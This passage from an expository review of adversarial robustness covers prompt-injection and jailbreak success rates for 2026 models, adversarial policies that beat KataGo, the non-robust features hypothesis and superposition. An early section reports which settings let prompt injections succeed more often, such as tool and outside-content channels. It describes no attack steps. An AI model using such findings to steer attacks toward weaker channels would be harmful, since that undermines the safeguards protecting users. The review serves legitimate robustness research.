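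Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller, openly available models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. If an attacker could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when attacked inputs resemble the training data. If so, models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, would benefit most.

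### Evidence from the models of 2026

The newest models resist attacks much better than their predecessors. Anthropic tested its browser agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader outside test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

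These comparisons do not isolate the effect of capability, because developers also improve their defences. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra had also received new robustness training.

Comparisons across developers show only a weak link between robustness and performance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. *BASIS* (2026) likewise found that size alone did not determine resistance across six smaller models. With weak prompt templates, larger models could still follow instructions planted in the data.

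The same model's resistance to attack also varies between settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, while those arriving through tools and outside content worked more often.

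Even without an attacker, capability does not reliably predict robustness. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models realistic office and software tasks, then removed necessary information, added irrelevant material or introduced errors. Average scores fell by 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on the other, relative to the original scores. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a general capability index, yet on one set of tasks Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while Flash's fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

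### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go provides a clear example of high capability without robustness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it was playing at superhuman strength, but lost to amateur players. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their main strategy exploited KataGo's errors in evaluating ring-shaped groups of stones, which let them surround and capture those groups.

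Go should have been an easy case for robustness, because a player has a limited set of legal moves, the programs play far better than people, and the purpose of the game is to play well against a hostile opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between ordinary and robust performance. They tested three defences.

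KataGo's developers had already added positions from the known attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but further training of the attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. That training used 8% as much computation as the defence.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, still won 81% of games against it when the program used a search setting well above superhuman strength.

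They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. Attackers won 78% of games against this program, according to Scientific American. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Searching more before each move helped KataGo, much as longer reasoning helps language models, but did not remove the weakness. One attacker still won 56% of games against a 2024 version that searched about 1,000 times more than superhuman play requires. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that learns mostly from games against itself rarely meets a strategy it would not choose.

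Go also shows why the link between capability and robustness depends on what robustness means. Accuracy after a natural shift is an average over many inputs, so general improvements tend to raise it if the models are similar and the shift does not change the features they rely on. An attacker, by contrast, needs only one weakness and can keep searching for it. A stronger model may have fewer weaknesses, but resistance to attacks improves reliably only when developers train for it, or when the model has clear rules and enough time to apply them. Even then, a new attack may defeat a defence that stops every known one.

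## Do classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on such textures, and that attacks work by reversing them. If they are right, a network that ignores these textures may become robust but lose some accuracy. The rival view is that adversarial examples are bugs, meaning quirks of a particular network that have nothing to do with telling classes apart, so fixing them should not reduce accuracy.

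### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging permitted change δ:

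$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the worked example based on Tsipras and colleagues, an attack of size 0.2 lowers the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.70. The same attack lowers the usefulness of the average of the 900 weak features from 0.95 to −0.95.

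The definition is very broad. Suppose someone adds to a robust feature a term that hardly varies across real images but that an attacker can change a lot. The sum predicts the label about as well as the original feature did, but it counts as non-robust even though its useful part is still robust. Goh (2019) described such mixtures in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues test the narrower and more interesting claim that the patterns attacks change are themselves predictive.

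### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Their first experiment tries to remove fragile patterns from the training images of CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, here with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, such as a cat, and a second one chosen at random, such as a truck.
3. Adjust the truck's pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to the cat.
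4. Label the result "cat", and repeat for every training image.

The patterns that the robust network uses now match the label. Any others should be left over from the randomly chosen picture and so carry no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

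| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave the new network some robustness, so ordinary training does not always produce a completely fragile classifier. But the network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap when they repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy and ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 2.0%.

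Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. They rebuilt the images a second time, using the features of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new images looked much like those rebuilt from an ordinary network's features, so the network trained on the first set had apparently learned fragile patterns too. Rebuilding an image from robust features seems to carry over some fragile ones, which ordinary training then uses.

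### Images that look mislabelled

The second experiment asks whether fragile patterns alone can teach a network to classify:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
4. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

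To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong. A picture labelled "deer" may clearly show a cat. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels in two ways. In the random version, a cat may get any label. In the deterministic version, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every bird "cat".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
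|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes. The new networks did far better, even though nothing a person could see in the training images indicated the right answer.

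The deterministic version is the stricter test because the visible content is misleading. Random labels make cat shapes useless for predicting the label, whereas deterministic labels train a network that relies on those shapes to classify them as "deer", so it will misclassify every real cat. A network can do well on real images only by learning from the slight alterations. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on deterministic labels gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, the one it would give if it relied on visible shapes, only 16.2% of the time.

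A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They altered the images by attacking a robust network, and a new network trained on those images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Small changes can barely alter the patterns that a robust network uses, so the new network could learn only from the visible shapes.

The result has held up well. The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the work. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, reproduced it independently. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with deterministic ones. Fragile patterns can therefore be enough to classify many images, but these figures do not measure how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy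 comes from them.

### Did something else teach the network?

A small alteration might also slightly change a robust feature. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Assigning new labels at random removes any link between the feature and the label, but the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label's value. A network can learn from this weak link, and the same feature is ten times as strong in real images.

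Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten simple, provably robust features. A linear classifier trained on the randomly labelled set with only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on real images. More complex robust features might have leaked more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the figure for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the accuracy than the comparison suggests.

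With deterministic labels, Goh's classifier reached only 6.8% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Robust features in these images still indicate the original class, and a small alteration cannot reverse them. The original team replied that they had designed the deterministic version partly for this reason, and Goh agreed that fragile patterns plausibly account for most of its accuracy.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a network can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as the mistakes a first network makes on ordinary images, so the second network may just have been copying the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this description but argued that it supports their case, because copying a pattern improves accuracy on new images only if the pattern predicts their labels. For example, if the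 first network calls a horse on grass a "frog", a second network trained on that label may learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true in the dataset.

### Attacks that exploit only bugs

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples fit the rival view. He altered images so that one network assigned them a chosen wrong class while ten similar networks still classified them correctly. This makes the attack less likely to use patterns that the networks share. He then repeated the deterministic experiment on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

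| Attack | Success against the target network | Success against a new network | True labels after training on the altered images | Shifted labels after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target almost every time but rarely fooled another network, and a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about real ones. The PGD row also qualifies the original result, because the new network learned fragile patterns but followed the visible shapes more often. Networks therefore do not always prefer fragile patterns to visible shapes when the two conflict.

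Bugs can also arise when the data have no fragile direction. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with slight noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. With the two colours set to −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test image.

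Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that these would leave networks vulnerable even if every bug were fixed.

How often attacks exploit bugs seems to depend on the budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how much the altered images changed the average output of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. They compared this change with the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. A change of less than a tenth of that difference suggests a bug, and the last column below shows how often this happened.

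| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that look like bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the PGD attack almost always changes patterns that the other networks also use. The measure would miss a flaw shared by all networks of the same design, so it may understate the number of bugs.

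The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. Earlier work had found that it gives some robustness without lowering standard accuracy. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of apparent bugs from 64% to 28%. But it did nothing to protect shared patterns. An attacker could still manipulate them with an average change of about 3/255, compared with about 13/255 in an adversarially trained network. Robustness against bugs may therefore be possible with almost no loss of standard accuracy, while robustness to larger attacks requires a network to change which patterns it uses.

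### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images. This is easier to explain if both networks have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data than if adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five architectures on the deterministically relabelled images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50. Nakkiran's results fit the same trend, since his attacks did not transfer to other networks and networks trained on the attacked images learned nothing useful from them.

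The patterns that networks share are not always the most fragile ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images rebuilt from other networks' features. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from one adversarially trained with a tiny ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class largely failed to transfer from an ordinary network to other architectures, but transferred far better from the slightly robust one.

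Transfer also depends on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on labels with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Attacks transferred easily between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. If fragile patterns are in the data, apparently not every network learns them.

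### Are the patterns real, and are they separate?

Li and colleagues went further and concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and so not truly useful. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from either robust or non-robust features, and compared each network's accuracy with its accuracy when trained on the original images. Even with the least successful of the four, robust features preserved 79% of the original accuracy, while non-robust features preserved only 31%.

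This is good evidence that fragile patterns are less widely useful, but it does not show that they are useless for classification. The rebuilt images show a visible object unrelated to the label, and a method that learns without labels is likely to represent that object and ignore a faint texture. Its low score shows that it did not learn the texture, but the texture may still predict the class well. The conflict between standard and robust accuracy in ordinary classifiers depends on how well such patterns predict the class.

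Springer and colleagues asked whether fragile patterns are related to what people see. A network might respond to an accidental trace in the dataset that has nothing to do with the object. Or it might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which is easy to alter but belongs to the same dog that a robust network recognises by its shape. In the second case, the patterns would be less alien than they look, and people might be able to understand them.

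Researchers tested whether fragile and robust patterns are related by training networks on deterministically relabelled images, where only fragile patterns could help, and testing them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, they scored between 22% and 24% on images rebuilt from networks with budgets of 1/16 to 1. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, they scored barely above that, between 11% and 14%. The evidence for a connection is therefore fairly clear on ImageNet but thin on CIFAR-10. It agrees with Crawford and colleagues' finding that fragile patterns survive in images rebuilt from robust features.

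### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also built a mathematical model that shows why a predictive pattern can be fragile. In this model, two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. The learner estimates the means and variances, then assigns each input to the more likely class.

Suppose a classifier uses two independent features. The first has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so the features are equally informative. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 20.

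An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the first feature by half a standard deviation or the second by five. The ℓ2 norm treats these changes as equally large, but relative to the data the second is ten times as big. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability in this model to that mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data. If the attacker pays a penalty C for larger changes, the extra loss from the attack is, up to a constant factor,

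$$\sum_i\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i. With C = 200, the sum is 3.01 for the two features above. If the same total variance were split equally between them, it would be only 0.04. Ilyas and colleagues proved that an equal split always gives the lowest value, because the two measures of distance then agree.

Adversarial training leaves the estimated means alone but makes the learner act as if each variance were larger:

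$$\sigma_{\text{robust}}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here λ falls as the training budget grows. With λ = 10, the first variance rises only from 1 to 1.19, but the second rises from 0.01 to 0.14. The weights become about 1.7 and 1.5, so the classifier relies much less on the fragile feature.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
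|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (weights 2 and 20) | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| After adversarial training (weights 1.7 and 1.5) | 98.5% | 93.4% |
| First feature alone | 97.7% | 93.3% |

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained toy neural networks drop non-robust features altogether, so the features they store overlap less.

The model explains a mechanism, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in photographs, because such simple data can be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on one simple task with normally distributed classes, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when it trains against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which does not happen on CIFAR-10.

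### What a network loses by ignoring fragile patterns

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random relabelling test on five medical image datasets. Their networks did better than chance on all five, although leakage may have helped. They also compared ordinary with adversarial training. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% when the slides were blurred or otherwise corrupted. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on ordinary images and, except on one set of chest X-rays, raised it by 8 to 33 points on corrupted ones. Which network is better for a hospital depends on how closely its images will match the training data.

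Fragile patterns can also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them and the robust network alone on 4.3%, so the robust network's overall accuracy was 5.7 points lower. Removing fine detail from the images that only the robust network got right let the ordinary network classify up to 32% of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had misled it. But some of the disagreement is probably chance, since any two networks make somewhat different mistakes.

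Fragile patterns help on balance, but whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on whether they add information that robust patterns lack. In the two-feature example they do, because each feature has its own noise, and ignoring the second lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 97.7%. If the second feature were instead always exactly one tenth of the first, its means and standard deviation would be the same as before, and it would be just as predictive and just as fragile. But a classifier that ignored it would lose no accuracy, because the first feature would already contain all of its information.

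The relabelling experiments would detect a useful, non-robust feature in both cases, so they cannot show whether ignoring that feature would reduce accuracy. The connected patterns that Springer and colleagues describe could resemble the second case. If a dog's shape and the texture of its nose both indicate that it is a dog, a network that recognises the shape well enough may not need the texture.

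Ilyas and colleagues make the same point with a task on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training selects a fragile classifier that uses a predictive but easily altered feature. Adversarial training produces a classifier that does not use that feature and is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out such a classifier only for distributions where the robust feature is sometimes wrong and fragile features can correct its errors.

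It is still unclear whether photographs are like that. The losses that Mouton and colleagues measured may mean that fragile patterns carry information that robust ones don't, or that the network had too few images to learn the robust patterns fully, as was partly the case on CIFAR-10.

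## Does storing many features in few neurons make models fragile?

The non-robust features hypothesis attributes fragility to patterns in the data. Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If an attacker can exploit this overlap, the network may be fragile even when each feature would be robust on its own.

### Two features in one dimension

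Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress a list of feature values x and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The compressed version h has fewer dimensions than x. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, b is an adjustable offset called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1.

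Suppose two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, must share one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the values are 0.8 and 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Alternatively, the network can store only x₁ and always output the average value of x₂.

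The better choice depends on how often the features are active, meaning above zero. If each is active 5% of the time, both are active in one input in 400. Sharing then gives an average squared error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for dropping the second feature. If both are always active, the error is 0.33 for sharing and 0.08 for dropping.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in larger toy networks. When features were always active, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. Without the ReLU, which filters out small errors, this superposition never lowers the loss.

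### How overlap helps an attacker

Interference is the effect of one stored feature on the reading of another. It depends on the overlap between their directions, which is the dot product of the two direction vectors. If feature i has value aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the network reads feature j as

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Suppose a target feature is absent from an input, and its direction overlaps with those of 100 other features by 0.1 each. If one of the others is active with value 1, it adds 0.1 to the target's reading, and a bias of −0.1 cancels this. If an attacker instead raises all 100 features from 0 to 0.05, they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the target's reading is 0.4 even after the bias.

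How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, an attacker could move the target's reading by 0.05 without overlap and by 0.55 with it. The advantage is much smaller for an ℓ2 attacker. The 100 small changes have an ℓ2 size of 0.5, and a change of that size to the target feature alone would also move its reading by 0.5. The best ℓ2 attack of that size changes all 101 features and moves the reading by about 0.71.

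The example assumes the attacker can set each feature directly, as in the toy networks. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only pixels and may not be able to raise 100 chosen features at once.

### Why this would connect all three properties

Superposition lets a network of a given width store more features, which should make it more capable. It also makes neurons harder to interpret, because some must respond to several features, and it gives an attacker many small ways to change the value the network computes for each feature. Reducing the overlap between features would then make a network more robust and easier to interpret, but the network could store fewer features.

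In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and capacity is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues listed similar predictions but hesitated to apply them to real networks. They also noted that unlimited data would not remove the problem, because superposition can be the best solution for a network of limited width.

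The conflict would therefore come from the model's limited size, and a wide enough network could avoid it. But in practice, wider networks may store more features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that language models have a long tail of useful concepts to learn, so the number of features can grow with the width of the network.

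Neurons can also be hard to interpret without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, one along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are hard to interpret, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that neurons with several meanings are not proof of superposition.

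### Tests in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with ℓ2 changes of up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's size.

Gorton and Lewis explored both directions in networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, and the two measures had a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack Elhage and colleagues used. This experiment does not isolate the effect of overlap, because the data changed too.

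The second experiment kept the data fixed and added adversarial training, which lowered the number of features per dimension. In one matched pair of networks, the average overlap in the robust network was about half that in the ordinary one.

The number of features did not fully determine how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs, even though this put two features in each dimension. This is probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few ways to influence it. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

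### A test on ImageNet networks

Testing the idea in real networks is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the features a network stores or a way to change their overlap directly. Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

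Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct when there are fewer features to separate. They could think of no other explanation, but a plausible one is that a network trained to ignore small changes discards much of the detail in an image. Its activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlapped just as much.

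They also counted the autoencoder features that were active on ordinary and attacked images. In the last of the network's four stages, a PGD attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks push many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, possibly because it is weaker than PGD. An increase in active features does not show that overlap between features caused the error.

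### Do attacks follow the pattern of overlap?

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. If attacks exploit overlap, the directions that a network has learned should reveal which inputs an attacker will change. Their toy task gives each class its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best ℓ2 attack from class s to class t changes the inputs of class c in proportion to

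$$v_c\cdot(v_t-v_s)$$

For example, suppose a network stores class 1 along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1) and class 3 along (0.71, −0.71). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs of classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41, so the largest change is to a class that is neither the original nor the target. If class 3 lay along (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attack would not change its input.

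PGD attacks closely matched these predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack could change the network's answer only by changing the input's correct class.

The arrangement of features also explained when attacks transferred between toy networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

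Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the overlap to predict how the scores of classes other than the original and the target would change, and compared this prediction with the actual change. The table shows the results for their vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted effects | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
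|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the overlap was large, it predicted the side effects of an attack well. For instance, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". But reducing the overlap hardly helped the network resist attacks. The network with two dimensions kept 20% of its correct answers under attack, and the one with ten dimensions kept 15%.

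Stevinson and colleagues use the flat accuracy under attack to argue that vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. This result is also hard to reconcile with the superposition account, because a fivefold reduction in overlap left the classifiers about as fragile as before. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, but the experiment did not measure overlap there. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

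### Does adversarial training reduce the number of features?

If robustness requires less overlap, adversarial training should make a network of fixed width store fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that adversarial training sometimes makes the network store more features.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they computed an effective number of features:

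$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

F is 4 when four features share the activation equally, but only about 1.2 when one feature has 97% of it and the other three have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, where the true arrangement is known, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the correct values.

The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. It raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Width also mattered, since single-layer networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every version of a handwritten digit task, while those with 512 gained features even with all ten digits.

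In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some features.

This seems to contradict the ImageNet result from Gorton and Lewis, who also used ResNet-18. But ImageNet has far more classes than CIFAR-10, so the same network may have had spare capacity on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The two studies also measured different things. The effective number of features can rise because a network uses the same features more evenly. A network can also store more features while arranging them more safely.

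Some of Bereska and colleagues' results also remain unexplained. On three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below its starting point. Even so, the increases are evidence against the claim that robustness always requires a network to store fewer features.

### Which features does a network drop?

When adversarial training removes features, it may remove the fragile ones first. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tests this in toy networks with 20 dimensions and 100 features, of which 30 are robust by design and 70 are not. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100. The 30 features left after adversarial training still outnumbered the 20 dimensions, so superposition decreased but did not disappear.

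The match is perfect partly because the experiment's settings made it easy to achieve. The robust features had an amplitude of 6.0 and the non-robust features 0.2, so a non-robust feature could never exceed 0.2. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's size, which came almost entirely from the robust features. The budget was therefore at least 0.9, enough to overwrite several non-robust features completely. A network gains little from storing features that an attacker can replace at will, even if it has room to keep them all separate.

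The sparsity range, in which features were zero between 78% and 90% of the time, was also selected, because adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features there. At 98% and above, both kinds of network kept all features. The task was to reconstruct the input, so every lost feature counted as an error, even if a classifier could do without it.

### How the two explanations differ

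The superposition account and the non-robust features hypothesis share several predictions. Under both, adversarial training can lower accuracy by making a network give up useful features. Both can also explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data.

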